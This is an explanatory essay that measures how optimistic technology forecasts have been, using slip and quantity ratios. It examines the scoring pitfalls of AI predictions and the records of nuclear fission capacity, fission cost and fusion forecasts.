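# Do Technology Leaders Forecast Too Optimistically? The Track Records and What They Mean for Advanced AI

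## What counts as a systematically optimistic forecast

A technology forecast is a claim about when a technology will arrive, what it will be able to do, what it will cost or how many people will use it. Many of the best-known forecasts come from the people building the technology, and AI has revived an old dispute about how much those forecasts are worth. One side holds that technology leaders have always promised too much, so nobody should take AI executives' dates at face value. In the campaign essay *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) cites Bill Gates's claim in 2004 that spam would be gone within two years and Elon Musk's claim some fifteen years ago that a man would walk on Mars within ten. The other side replies that some industries, especially chipmaking, delivered roughly what they announced. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026)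 scored AI forecasts against 18 months of progress and concluded that company leaders had been a little too optimistic, while nearly everybody else had expected too little.

Both sides are talking about a pattern of errors, and we can check for that pattern once we define what counts as an error and what makes an error optimistic or pessimistic.

### The direction and the size of an error

A forecast is optimistic if the technology arrives later, costs more, performs worse or appears in smaller quantity than predicted, and pessimistic if the error runs the other way. Neither term is a judgement about whether the technology is beneficial. A prediction that machines will put half the workforce out of a job by 2030 is optimistic if this doesn't happen until 2045, even though the prediction sounds gloomy.

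For dates, the convenient measure is the slip ratio: the time an event actually took, divided by the time forecast, both counted from the day of the forecast. Suppose the head of an invented battery company says in 2010 that a new cell will be on sale in 2014, and it reaches the shops in 2022. The forecast allowed four years and the event took twelve, so the slip ratio is 3. An event that arrives on time has a slip ratio of 1. For amounts there is the quantity ratio, the amount forecast divided by the amount that came about. An invented agency that expects 500 power stations by a certain year and gets 200 has a quantity ratio of 2.5. Above 1 is optimistic in both cases. (With costs a low forecast is the optimistic one, so one has to turn the fraction over and divide the actual cost by the forecast cost.)

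Musk's AI forecasts provide a real example. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) quotes Musk's April 2024 guess that AI would be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025, about 20 months later. In August 2026, Musk said AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus reads this as the old prediction with a later date. If he is right and the new date holds, the 2024 forecast will have a slip ratio of 44 months over 20, or 2.2. But the two statements differ slightly, and a strict scorer would treat them as separate forecasts. Todd's rule of thumb is that what AI company leaders expected in six months took between six and 18, which is a slip ratio of 1 to 3.

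Ratios of actual to forecast time allow comparison between forecasts of very different lengths. A two-year delay triples the time of a one-year forecast but adds only a tenth to a twenty-year one. However, an ordinary average of these ratios can mislead. If one event takes twice as long as forecast (a ratio of 2) and another takes half as long (0.5), the errors are proportionally equal and in opposite directions, yet the ratios average 1.25, which looks like optimism. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1.

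How far off a group of forecasters is, and whether it leans one way, are separate matters that people constantly run together. The signed error of a date is the actual year minus the forecast year, positive when the event comes late and negative when it comes early. Its average over many forecasts measures bias. The absolute error is the same number without its sign, and its average measures inaccuracy. Here are five invented forecasts, each of which gave a technology ten years:

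| Technology | Years forecast | Years taken | Signed error | Absolute error | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | −7 | 7 | 0.3 |
| B | 10 | 6 | −4 | 4 | 0.6 |
| C | 10 | 11 | +1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| D | 10 | 14 | +4 | 4 | 1.4 |
| E | 10 | 16 | +6 | 6 | 1.6 |
| Average | 10 | 10 | 0 | 4.4 | 1.0 |

These forecasters miss by more than four years on average in their ten-year forecasts, but they have no bias, so their record doesn't help correct their next forecast. Suppose five other people make ten-year forecasts that come true after 11, 12, 12, 12 and 13 years. They miss by only two years on average, but they are systematically optimistic because the events always come later than they forecast. Adding two years to each of their forecasts reduces the average miss to 0.4 years. The dispute over executives is therefore about bias, since their record gives a reason to discount their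 forecasts only if their errors tend to be optimistic.

Distinguishing systematic optimism from chance takes many forecasts. If events were equally likely to arrive earlier or later than predicted, five in a row would all arrive late once in 32 times. Forecasts from one industry are also not independent, since a recession or a withdrawn subsidy delays every project at once, and forecasters copy each other. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI predictions for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that one widely used collection held far fewer independent opinions than entries, because about 70% of it came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012.

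Overconfidence is different from optimism. Carlini (2025) asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI progress, such as what percentage of entrants in a programming contest the best AI system would beat. People could have given a range of 0 to 100, which was certain to contain the answer. Instead, they gave ranges so narrow that at most half of them could be right, whatever the answer was. A range that is too narrow can miss in either direction, so overconfidence alone doesn't show that a forecaster is optimistic.

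### What kind of claim it was

Some of the statements that critics score were goals, not forecasts. OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of an online textbook, defines forecasting as predicting the future as accurately as possible from the information available, and goals as what one would like to have happen. A target is a goal with a date or a number attached, and the people who set it need not think it likely. Managers may set an unachievable date to make their staff hurry. Targets can also be too easy. OTexts' *Key principles*, from the same textbook, says that people who know a forecast will serve as a target may set it low to beat it more easily.

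In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car programme, said his team was committed to making sure that his eleven-year-old son would not need a driving licence at sixteen. A year later Mark Zuckerberg said one of Facebook's goals for the next five to ten years was to beat human performance at the main senses and at general cognition. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failures, marks both statements as falsified, although both men were describing goals. Such statements arguably still count, because an executive who announces a target in public knows that many listeners will take it as a predicted date, but they should be counted separately from forecasts.

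Commercial announcements need the same care. Lee (2025), in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, compared the mood of the AI industry to that of the self-driving industry in 2018, when Fiat Chrysler announced that Google's sister company Waymo would buy up to 62,000 of its minivans. The 62,000 was a maximum, so a quantity ratio that divides it by the number of minivans Waymo bought would mistake a maximum for a forecast.

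A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition, such as a level of funding, is met. Otherwise, it is neither right nor wrong. In a 1959 forecast that Muehlhauser reprints, the mathematician I. J. Good estimated that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. His estimate assumed that someone would build one in the next hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. Omitting that condition turns his estimate of how long a successful effort would take into a prediction that the brain would arrive between 1972 and 1989. Forecasters can also use conditions as excuses, so a scorer should accept only those they stated beforehand.

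A forecast can also be right about capability and wrong about deployment. A capability forecast is about what a technology will be able to do, while a deployment forecast is about how widely people will use it or how it will affect work and the economy. Use can trail ability by many years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That increase is evidence against his advice about training, but we can't tell from it whether software read scans better than radiologists did by 2021, which was the part of his claim that had a date.

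AI executives have run into the gap between what AI can do and how quickly it spreads. Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had met more resistance to the spread of AI than he expected and found the pace "surprisingly slow" given what was possible. Todd found that scores on AI tests had far exceeded most forecasts, while large effects on GDP and employment had yet to appear. A forecaster can be pessimistic about AI's capabilities and optimistic about its economic effects at the same time.

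It also matters who made the forecast, because incentives differ. An executive speaks for a single firm, which may need investors. The head of a public agency has a budget to defend, and an industry body may publish dates partly to help its members and their suppliers coordinate. Academic researchers want grants and attention, but they usually have less money at stake in a particular year. Arguments about executives often rely on forecasts by scientists. The first five entries in the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, for example, come from the scientists Herbert Simon, Allen Newell, Good and Marvin Minsky. Their mistakes are evidence about early AI research, and only indirectly about executives.

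### Traps in scoring

Many forecasts are too vague to score. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, in a class that Edge (2015) published, observed that prominent pundits have learned to sound daring while leaving out the conditions, time frame and likelihood, so that nobody can assess their accuracy. In 1957 Simon said that machines would "in a visible future" handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does, which gives no date from which to calculate a slip ratio. Assessors may be tempted to supply a missing date themselves, as the Archive does with a 2016 remark by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who thought that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person under a second, "either now or in the near future". The Archive gives Ng until 2021 and then marks the forecast as falsified.

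The event being forecast can be as unclear as its date. Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said in 2007 that the iPhone would not get "any significant market share", a remark that often tops lists of the worst technology predictions. Shortform's *The Challenge of Measuring Forecast Accuracy*, a summary of a book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, notes that the iPhone had 42% of the American smartphone market but 6% of the world market for mobile phones of all kinds. Ballmer's remark looks ridiculous against the first figure but defensible against the second. This ambiguity is a serious problem for forecasts of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, because two executives who both say "AGI by 2030" may be predicting different things. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, point out that OpenAI's charter reserves the term for systems that work largely on their own and do most paid kinds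 of work better than people can, whereas Zuckerberg has said that he has no short definition to offer.

When forecasts are stated as probabilities, only a series of them can show whether the probabilities were too high. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. The Archive lists this as falsified, but someone who says 60% should be wrong four times in ten.

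Forecasts that are not yet due also distort the count. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its twelve forecasts, with one hit and four misses, a success rate of 20%. Those five are a poor sample of the twelve because the forecasts that fall due soonest tend to be the boldest. A cautious forecast for 2033 cannot yet raise the success rate, even if it will come true. A tally of hits and misses also hides successes that come late. Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took until 1997. The tally counts this as a miss, just like a forecast that never comes true, while the slip ratio is 4 because the wait was four times as long as he predicted.

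Slip ratios can also understate optimism if they leave out events that have not happened yet. Suppose that three engineers each promised a machine in 2016 and allowed five years. One machine worked in 2021, another in 2026, and the third still does not work at the end of 2026. The two finished machines have an average ratio of 1.5. The third machine's ratio has already passed 2 and is still rising, so leaving it out makes the group look more punctual than it is. An accurate record would include the ratio to date as a lower limit for any event that has not happened.

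People compiled some lists because the forecasts on them had failed. The Archive's only verdicts are "falsified" and "open", so it has no place for a forecast that came true. Such lists cannot show how often forecasts succeed, or whether they usually expect too much or too little. Jones's examples all expected too much, but those in *I think there is a world market for maybe five computers*, a University of Cape Town page of failed computing predictions, expected too little. One is from a business-book editor who in 1957 called data processing a fad that would not last the year. The direction of the error depends on which examples the compiler chose. The remedy is to choose the forecasts before their outcomes are known. The roboticist Rodney Brooks did this when he published a table of dated predictions on 1 January 2018, and he has since changed only the column that records what happened.

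Some famous failed forecasts may never have been made by the people credited with them. The best known is the remark in the title of the Cape Town page, which the page attributes to Thomas Watson, chairman of IBM, in 1943. Kevin Maney, who wrote a biography of Watson, doubts that he said anything like it. Maney checked half a dozen well-known sayings by technology leaders and found one of them genuine, according to *A fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (Bott, 2005). In *Our Daily Bleg*, Shapiro, who edits the *Yale Book of Quotations*, cites an IBM account that traces the story to a shareholders' meeting in April 1953. There Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., said that the company had taken the plans for a single model, the IBM 701, to some 20 potential customers. IBM had expected orders for five machines and got orders for 18. The earliest "world market" version that Shapiro's dictionary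 had found is in a 1981 book of misguided predictions.

So the forecast on record concerned one product and one sales trip, and its quantity ratio was 5/18, or about 0.28, which is heavily pessimistic. The opinion behind the legend did exist. According to History of Computer Communications' *The Entrance of IBM*, *Business Week* reported in 1963 that the prevailing view in 1950 had been that eight or ten giant "electronic brains" would satisfy everyone's needs. But this is evidence of general opinion, so it can't be counted as a forecast by IBM's chairman.

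AI forecasts have a similar problem. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. The Archive lists this as a forecast by Minsky that failed in 1978, but Minsky vehemently denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found many obvious errors in the article, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing".

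## Nuclear fission: capacity and cost forecasts since 1954

The best-known forecast about nuclear power is genuine, unlike the one about five computers attributed to Watson. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". The AEC was responsible for both developing and regulating nuclear power, so critics have long treated the phrase as an official promise that the industry broke.

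Defenders of the industry reply that Strauss meant fusion, not the fission that powers today's nuclear plants. Fission splits heavy atoms, while fusion joins light ones and has yet to supply a customer with electricity. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, argued in 1980 that Strauss did not name the source of his cheap power because he could not discuss the AEC's fusion programme, which was secret in 1954. Thomas Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, writes in the agency's *Too Cheap to Meter* that he found nothing in Strauss's papers to support this. The speech was mainly about fission. When radio reporters asked Strauss a few days later about the phrase and about commercial power from "atomic piles" (fission reactors), he said that the day might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect.

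So Strauss almost certainly meant fission, but he told the science writers that a serious government body should not make predictions and that he was making his as a private person. The electricity industry disowned them. The president of Cleveland's power company called the idea a myth, since fuel accounted for so little of a customer's bill. Makhijani (2004), a critic of nuclear power, says that free fuel would still have left 85% of the cost of supplying a household, because most of that cost is for generating equipment and power lines. He also quotes C. G. Suits, director of research at General Electric, who said in 1951 that atomic power was expensive and would stay unattractive for a long time.

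Official opinion in the United States was closer to Suits's view than to Strauss's. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) reports that none of the AEC's reactor projects in late 1953 looked likely to produce significant civilian power within the decade. Some people questioned the plan for the first full-scale plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, because it had no chance of generating electricity economically. British planners were bolder, hoping for seven mills (0.7 cents) per kilowatt-hour from their first plants and expecting every new power station to be nuclear by 1975. *Nuclear power plants*, an assessment from the time, called the cost estimate rather optimistic and suggested that Britain might be able to reach it only by subsidising the plutonium that the reactors made as a by-product.

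### Forecasts of capacity in 1980 and 2000

Strauss gave no price or year, so forecasts of capacity are easier to score than his. Capacity is the most power that a set of plants can deliver at once, and a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt (GW). *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, a 1975 article by Goodman and Krymm for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), listed successive forecasts of how much nuclear capacity the United States would have in 1980.

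American nuclear capacity in 1980 turned out to be about 50 GW. Montgomery and Quirk (1978), in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, counted 59 American reactors with a total capacity of 39.8 GW at the end of 1976, and Pope, in *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*, puts the number running in 1980 at 71. Twelve more reactors of 0.9 GW each, the average size of those that entered service in 1976, would bring the total to just over 50 GW.

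| Year of forecast | Forecast for 1980 (GW) | Quantity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 1964 | 75 | 1.5 |
| 1966 | 95 | 1.9 |
| 1967 | 145 | 2.9 |
| 1970 | 150 | 3.0 |
| 1971 | 151 | 3.0 |
| 1972 | 132 | 2.6 |
| 1974 | 102 | 2.0 |

The 1962 forecast was too low. Montgomery and Quirk write that industry and government generally agreed at the time that nuclear power could not compete with coal and oil until the 1970s. Forecasts became more optimistic as power companies ordered more reactors: seven in 1965, 21 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Between 1966 and 1967, the forecast for 1980 rose by 50 GW, as much capacity as the country had in 1980.

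These forecasts for 1980 got worse for nine years, though forecasts should improve as their date approaches. Even the 1974 forecast was double the outcome, although forecasters could by then nearly count the reactors. Licensing and building one took at least seven years, so nearly every plant that would run in 1980 was already being licensed or built. At the end of 1974, the United States had 46 reactors in service and another 74 with construction permits. Six years later, only about 25 more were running.

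The forecasts for 2000 were much further off. Gielecki and Hewlett report in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* that in 1972 the AEC expected between 825 and 1,500 GW of American capacity. In December 1974 it narrowed the range to between 850 and 1,400 GW. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the country had 98 GW in 2000, so the quantity ratio of the 1972 forecast is between 8 and 15.

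Goodman and Krymm's reference case for 2000 was 3,600 GW of nuclear capacity worldwide. They also calculated a maximum of 5,300 GW, which they labelled hypothetical and used to test whether uranium supplies would be sufficient. Actual world capacity in 2000 was about 350 GW, roughly a tenth of the reference case.

Errors of this size come from compound growth. The AEC's lower forecast of December 1974 rose from 85 GW in 1980 to 850 GW in 2000, or 12% a year. The 1980 figure was 1.7 times actual capacity, and the 2000 figure was nearly nine times. Goodman and Krymm's reference case required growth of 16% a year from 1975, which would have looked to them like a slowdown because world capacity had grown by 36% a year since 1970. They knew how unreliable such figures had been, and wrote that any picture of nuclear power's future depended on the forecaster's optimism and on when he made his forecast.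 They still published the 3,600 GW figure, adding that it would hardly change if fossil fuel prices fell by a third.

The ratio also depends on whether the forecast is for gigawatts or for nuclear power's share of electricity. A forecast of the share can miss by much less, because the gigawatts also depend on how much electricity the country uses. In 1973 President Nixon said nuclear power would provide half of America's electricity by 2000. It provided 21% in 1993 and about a fifth in the early 2020s, so his forecast was too high by a factor of about 2.5.

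### Electricity that nobody needed

American electricity use doubled in the 1950s and again in the 1960s, and planners assumed it would keep growing by 7% or more a year. In the 1970s growth slowed to about 4%. Over the 25 years from 1975, 7% growth multiplies demand by 5.4 and 4% growth multiplies it by 2.7, so assuming the higher rate is enough to make a forecast for 2000 twice as high as it should be.

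Slower growth in electricity demand reduces the need for new plants proportionally more than it reduces total demand. A system growing by 7% a year needs seven new gigawatts each year for every hundred it already has, while one growing by 4% needs only four. Existing coal and hydroelectric plants could keep running, but nuclear power depended almost entirely on new plants, which utilities could cancel.

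Other energy forecasters made the same mistake. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences reproduces a set of forecasts from the early 1970s for total American energy use in 2000, and all of them were far too high. The one forecast of the period that came close was an attempt to show that a country could run on renewable energy, not a prediction from current trends.

The oil crisis of 1973 and 1974 did not make the forecasts come true, even though Goodman and Krymm thought it had strengthened the economic case for nuclear power. They estimated that reactor fuel would cost at most 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, against 16 for oil, and that the savings would repay the extra cost of building a nuclear plant within three or four years. But higher energy prices also led people to use less energy. In 1974, demand for electricity slowed more sharply than American utilities had ever seen, and they postponed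 36% of the reactors under construction.

The French government went ahead with a large expansion of nuclear power, but its expert commission, PEON, had overestimated how much electricity the country would use. Global Chance's *Nuclear Power*, a report critical of the French programme, traces the commission's forecasts from 1964. The first forecast of electricity use was 7% too high for 1970, 16% too high for 1980 and 35% too high for 1985. The 1973 report, on which the government based the expansion, forecast consumption of 750 terawatt-hours in 2000, but actual consumption was about 430.

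The state utility cancelled none of its orders, and France ended up with 58 reactors and about 64 GW. In its last reports, at the end of the 1970s, the commission had forecast 158 GW by 2000, a quantity ratio of 2.5. Overestimated demand explains only part of the gap, since by 1979 the experts had cut their estimate of electricity use in 2000 to between 530 and 700 terawatt-hours, or 1.2 to 1.6 times what France used. Another part came from fast breeders, reactors that produce more plutonium fuel as they run. They were to supply about 40 of the 158 GW, but France later largely gave them up.

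France's error was much smaller than the American one, which suggests that state commitment matters a good deal to whether a deployment forecast comes true. These failures are not independent, however, because American, French and international forecasters all extrapolated the same growth in demand.

### Reactors at a fixed price

American utilities ordered 52 reactors in 1966 and 1967. This is still odd, because they had a price to go on but almost nobody had experience of building a large reactor. At the end of 1967, the country had nine reactors in service, with a combined capacity of one gigawatt.

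In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build a reactor at Oyster Creek in New Jersey for $132 per kilowatt of capacity, with no subsidy. Coal plants then cost between $110 and $160 per kilowatt, and nuclear fuel was cheaper than coal, so for the first time a utility could choose a reactor just to save money. Westinghouse soon offered similar terms, and by mid-1966 the two companies had sold 13 of these "turnkey" plants. The manufacturer delivered each plant ready to operate and paid for any cost overrun. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs*, the companies wanted to get plants running to demonstrate their merits.

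The manufacturers lost heavily on the 13 plants. Montgomery and Quirk compared the utilities' reported costs with a later estimate of construction costs made for the AEC. The plants sold for $1.25 billion and cost $2.33 billion to build, or 1.9 times as much. Montgomery and Quirk call these figures educated guesses at best, but executives at the two companies also indicated a combined loss of around $1 billion.

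These losses are good evidence that General Electric and Westinghouse believed their forecasts and weren't just quoting low prices to attract investors or customers, because their contracts made them liable for the difference. Pope calls the plants loss leaders, meaning that the companies knew they would make no profit and hoped for later sales. Even on that view, they were too optimistic. Montgomery and Quirk relate one account in which General Electric's engineers expected to lose money on Oyster Creek but to break even once they had built two more like it, because costs would fall with practice. The company built seven turnkey reactors and lost an estimated $600 million.

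Montgomery and Quirk doubt that a loss-leader strategy explains much. The manufacturers stopped offering fixed prices in 1966, and most of what ruined the contracts happened afterwards. Labour costs, for instance, had been rising by about 5% a year and from 1967 rose by 30%. Nothing suggests that the manufacturers foresaw this while their customers did not, so their optimism seems to have been at least partly sincere.

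After the fixed-price guarantee ended, utilities still took the turnkey prices as a guide to what a reactor would cost. They now bore the risk, though they could usually pass their costs on to customers. In late 1966 Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, said that the reactors ordered that year would produce electricity 25% more cheaply than coal. One of the few public warnings came from the president of the National Coal Association, who pointed out in 1967 that General Electric had admitted in its annual report that its early nuclear contracts had lowered its earnings. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he was right that the prices were misleading.

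### What the plants cost

Montgomery and Quirk compared the average first estimate for the plants ordered in each year with the average cost of those that were complete by January 1977, in dollars per kilowatt:

| Year of order | First estimate | Actual cost | Actual ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 120 | 240 | 2.0 |
| 1966 | 125 | 240 | 1.9 |
| 1967 | 150 | 365 | 2.4 |
| 1968 | 155 | 460 | 3.0 |

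The utilities had not finished any of the reactors they ordered in 1969 and 1970. By April 1976 they had raised their cost estimates from $205 to $701 for the 1969 reactors and from $220 to $501 for the 1970 reactors.

The table leaves out plants that were still unfinished, and these were heading for higher costs than the finished ones, so the true ratios are worse. But the figures are not adjusted for inflation, so part of the overrun comes from the inflation of the 1970s, which hardly anyone foresaw in 1967. Ordinary construction inflation and higher interest rates would by themselves have roughly doubled the cost of a reactor between 1967 and 1976. They do not explain the whole increase, because from 1972 to 1976 they would have raised the cost by about 60%, and it rose by 136%.

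The AEC's first published estimate, which it commissioned in March 1968, was $135 per kilowatt for a large plant. It assumed no inflation, an unrealistically low interest rate and too small a bill of materials. The AEC's estimates rose to $250 in 1969 and $350 in January 1971. Utilities were slower to adjust and in 1971 still expected to pay about $300. Their initial estimates began to climb steeply only when bills for finished plants came in.

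Construction schedules also slipped. In September 1970 the president of Westinghouse Power Systems blamed the delays on the rush of orders in 1966 and 1967, and said that once the rush was over, plants should consistently take five years from order to operation. Reactors whose owners applied for a construction permit in 1970 took more than nine years from application to commercial service, so the slip ratio for his forecast is at least 1.8.

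He was partly right about the rush. A survey in March 1970 found labour trouble at 28 delayed plants, licensing delays at 25, late delivery of the reactor's pressure vessel at 21 and public opposition at 16. After 1970, regulation mattered more. In 1971 a court ruled that the AEC had to weigh every environmental effect of a plant before licensing it, and by October 1972 the ruling had delayed an estimated 48 plants. New safety rules also applied to plants that were already half built.

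Researchers disagree about how much of this to blame on opponents of nuclear power. The economist Irvin Bupp, who did the leading study of the period, thought the main cause was opponents' use of licensing hearings to drive up costs. Montgomery and Quirk agree that licensing became the largest cause after 1970 but think Bupp goes too far. The average wait for a construction permit also grew for uncontested applications, from about nine months for those made in 1966 to 28 months for those made in 1970, although only three were uncontested by then. Pope adds that most studies have found the cost of the safety rules largely justified.

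High costs, long delays and weak demand then reinforced each other. If a plant took nine years to build, the utility had to borrow for nine years, and utilities selling less electricity than planned could not afford the interest. In 1975 and 1976, utilities ordered seven reactors and cancelled 16. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) counts 222 GW of orders in the 12 years after the first private one, more than twice the capacity the country ever had in service. A 1968 plan for Washington State and its neighbours called for 20 large power plants by 1990, most of them nuclear. A group of public utilities started five reactors and finished one, seven years late and at about eight times the first cost estimate.

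The boom in American reactor orders had ended before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, though people often blame the accident for ending it. Utilities placed their last order of the period in 1978, and they completed none of the reactors they ordered from 1974 to 1978.

### Forecasts that were too low

By the 1990s, forecasts of nuclear power had gone from too high to too low. Nuclear Engineering International (2005) reviewed the yearly world outlooks of the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) and found that their forecasts for 2000 were generally too high for oil, gas and hydropower but consistently too low for nuclear power, even in the 1999 edition. The EIA's forecast of world nuclear capacity in 2020 rose from about 303 GW in its 2000 edition to 359 GW in 2002 and 411 GW in 2005. The World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power* gives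 the actual figure as 398 GW.

The EIA blamed the political climate after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster and the unsolved problem of nuclear waste. It had assumed that owners would close their reactors when the original licences expired. Instead, owners extended the licences and learned to shorten maintenance shutdowns. According to Nuclear Engineering International, people who knew the industry had expected this for years.

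In 2000 the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body separate from the IAEA, expected 323 GW in 2020. By its own method of counting there were 415 GW, so the quantity ratio is 0.78. An industry forecast from the same time, by a trade body called the Uranium Institute, did much better. It predicted 395 GW for 2020, within 1% of the 398 GW that the World Nuclear Association counts.

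This is modest evidence in favour of insiders. The World Nuclear Association, which picked the example, is a trade body. Its total for 2020 includes Japanese reactors that had been idle since the Fukushima accident in 2011, and without them the forecast would be a slight overestimate. The forecast was also easier to make than the AEC's in 1972, because much of it depended on how long existing reactors would last, which their owners were in a good position to know. The AEC had to guess how many reactors other people would decide to build.

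### New reactors, large and small

In 2005 the EIA expected no new American reactors to start up before 2025, which was nearly right. It also calculated that utilities would add 25 GW by 2025 if new reactors cost as little as Westinghouse, the manufacturer, estimated for its AP1000.

Congress passed new subsidies in the same year. According to AIER (2026), a free-market think tank, work then began on four reactors, but the owners abandoned two, and the other two entered service in 2023 and 2024 after repeated delays and large overruns. The two completed reactors are AP1000s at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, with a combined capacity of 2.2 GW. *Big reactors in small provinces* (2026), a Canadian blog post, gives their cost as US$36 billion, or about $16,000 per kilowatt. The 25 GW forecast was conditional on Westinghouse's costs, and that condition was plainly not met. The only other reactor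 the United States had finished since 1996, Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, entered service in 2016, 43 years after construction began.

Reactor sellers still quote less than the last buyer paid. The Canadian firm AtkinsRéalis is offering Poland three large reactors, reportedly for about C$15 billion each, while Vogtle's cost C$26 billion each in 2026 money. The design and country differ, so the lower figure may prove right, but nobody has yet built one at that price.

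Many in the industry now put their hopes in small modular reactors, which produce up to about 300 megawatts each and which manufacturers want to make largely in factories. The American firm NuScale planned to have its first one running in Idaho in 2029, but NuScale and its customers, a group of Utah utilities, cancelled the project in November 2023. In 2025 Ontario approved a small reactor at Darlington, due to be completed by the end of 2030. It is too early to judge that forecast, or most others for small reactors in the West. The economic case for these reactors depends on costs falling as a factory makes more of the same design, which is what General Electric's engineers reportedly counted on at Oyster Creek.

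Forecasts of world capacity are rising again too. The IAEA counted 377 GW in operation at the end of 2025, plus nearly 20 GW that was idle, and in 2026 it projected between 641 and 1,045 GW by 2050. In September 2026, the World Nuclear Association projected 1,467 GW by 2050 if governments meet their targets, developers complete the projects they have identified and existing plants keep running. Capacity would have to grow by 5.6% a year for 25 years to reach that level. Between 2002 and 2025, it grew by about 10% in total, even counting the idle reactors.

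## Fusion: seventy years of expected dates

Fission forecasters misjudged how many plants people would build and what they would cost, but those plants worked, whereas fusion forecasters have had to guess when there would be a working plant. A fusion machine has to heat hydrogen, usually the heavy forms deuterium and tritium, to about 100 million degrees and hold the plasma (an electrically charged gas) together long enough for its nuclei to join. Most programmes hold the plasma with magnetic fields, often in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak. Others fire lasers at a small pellet of fuel.

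No fusion machine has supplied a customer with electricity, so every forecast of fusion power whose date has passed was too early. The record is bound to look one-sided for now, because nobody can show that a forecast of 2080 is too late until a plant is running. The size of the misses and the reasons for them are therefore more informative than the fact that they were all too early.

### The first forecasts

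In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva. According to a history by the IAEA (2008), he predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Time's *The Atomic Future* (1955) reported a stronger claim, that fusion would supply useful electric power by 1975, and added that Bhabha considered his date conservative.

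Bhabha's slip ratio depends on which event we count as fulfilling his forecast. The ratio is about 2 if we count 1994, when an American tokamak produced 10.7 megawatts of fusion power, though it used more power than that. It is 3.4 if we count December 2022, when the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, got more energy out of a fuel pellet than the laser light had put in. If Bhabha meant electricity, as *Time* assumed, the ratio has reached 3.6 and is still rising.

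Others at the time, including Strauss, were more cautious. At a second Geneva conference in 1958, the British physicist John Cockcroft agreed with a colleague that it might well take ten years to reach break-even, the point at which fusion releases as much energy as goes in. He thought it would take at least another ten to learn whether an economic power station was feasible. The IAEA history treats 1958 as the year when realism replaced euphoria, but break-even took another 64 years, even counting only the laser light as input. Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, allowed until the end of the century for practical use, which was also too early.

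In 1968, David Rose of MIT said that full-scale development of fusion could begin within five years, and that fusion might take another 20 to 30 years to reach the power grid (reprinted in Temming, 2018, *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*). That would put fusion on the grid between 1993 and 2003. Rose's slip ratio is at least 1.7 measured against a 35-year forecast, and at least 2.4 measured against a 25-year one.

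### A plan with five timetables

American officials also set dates. Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, traces them through committee reports. In 1967 the AEC aimed to show within about ten years that fusion was scientifically feasible. In the early 1970s it expected a demonstration reactor in the mid-1990s, and by 1974 it expected one in the late 1990s.

In 1976 the AEC's successor, the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), published its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*. Unusually, the plan laid out five programmes, called Logics, each with its own budget, rather than giving a single date for a demonstration reactor.

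| Programme | Demonstration reactor running | Cost from 1978 until then ($ billion, 1978 prices) |
|---|---|---|
| I: steady research | perhaps never | not given |
| II: moderate growth | 2005 | 16.2 |
| III: aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
| IV: accelerated | 1993 | 14.8 |
| V: maximum effort | 1990 | 20.1 |

The middle three programmes cost about the same in total, because a slower programme has to pay its scientists for more years. With a larger annual budget, Congress could get a reactor sooner. Besides the funding, ERDA assumed that each experiment would justify building the next, and warned that under Logic III a single decision to wait for more results could delay the reactor from 1998 to 2004.

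The government chose a slower pace, and in 1976 officials told Congress that a demonstration reactor could not be ready before 2005 to 2010. Congress found this unacceptable, and its *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* of October 1980 set a national goal of operating a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century". The Act also declared that a shortage of funds, not technical barriers, was limiting progress, and that the programme's funding needed to double within seven years, after adjusting for inflation.

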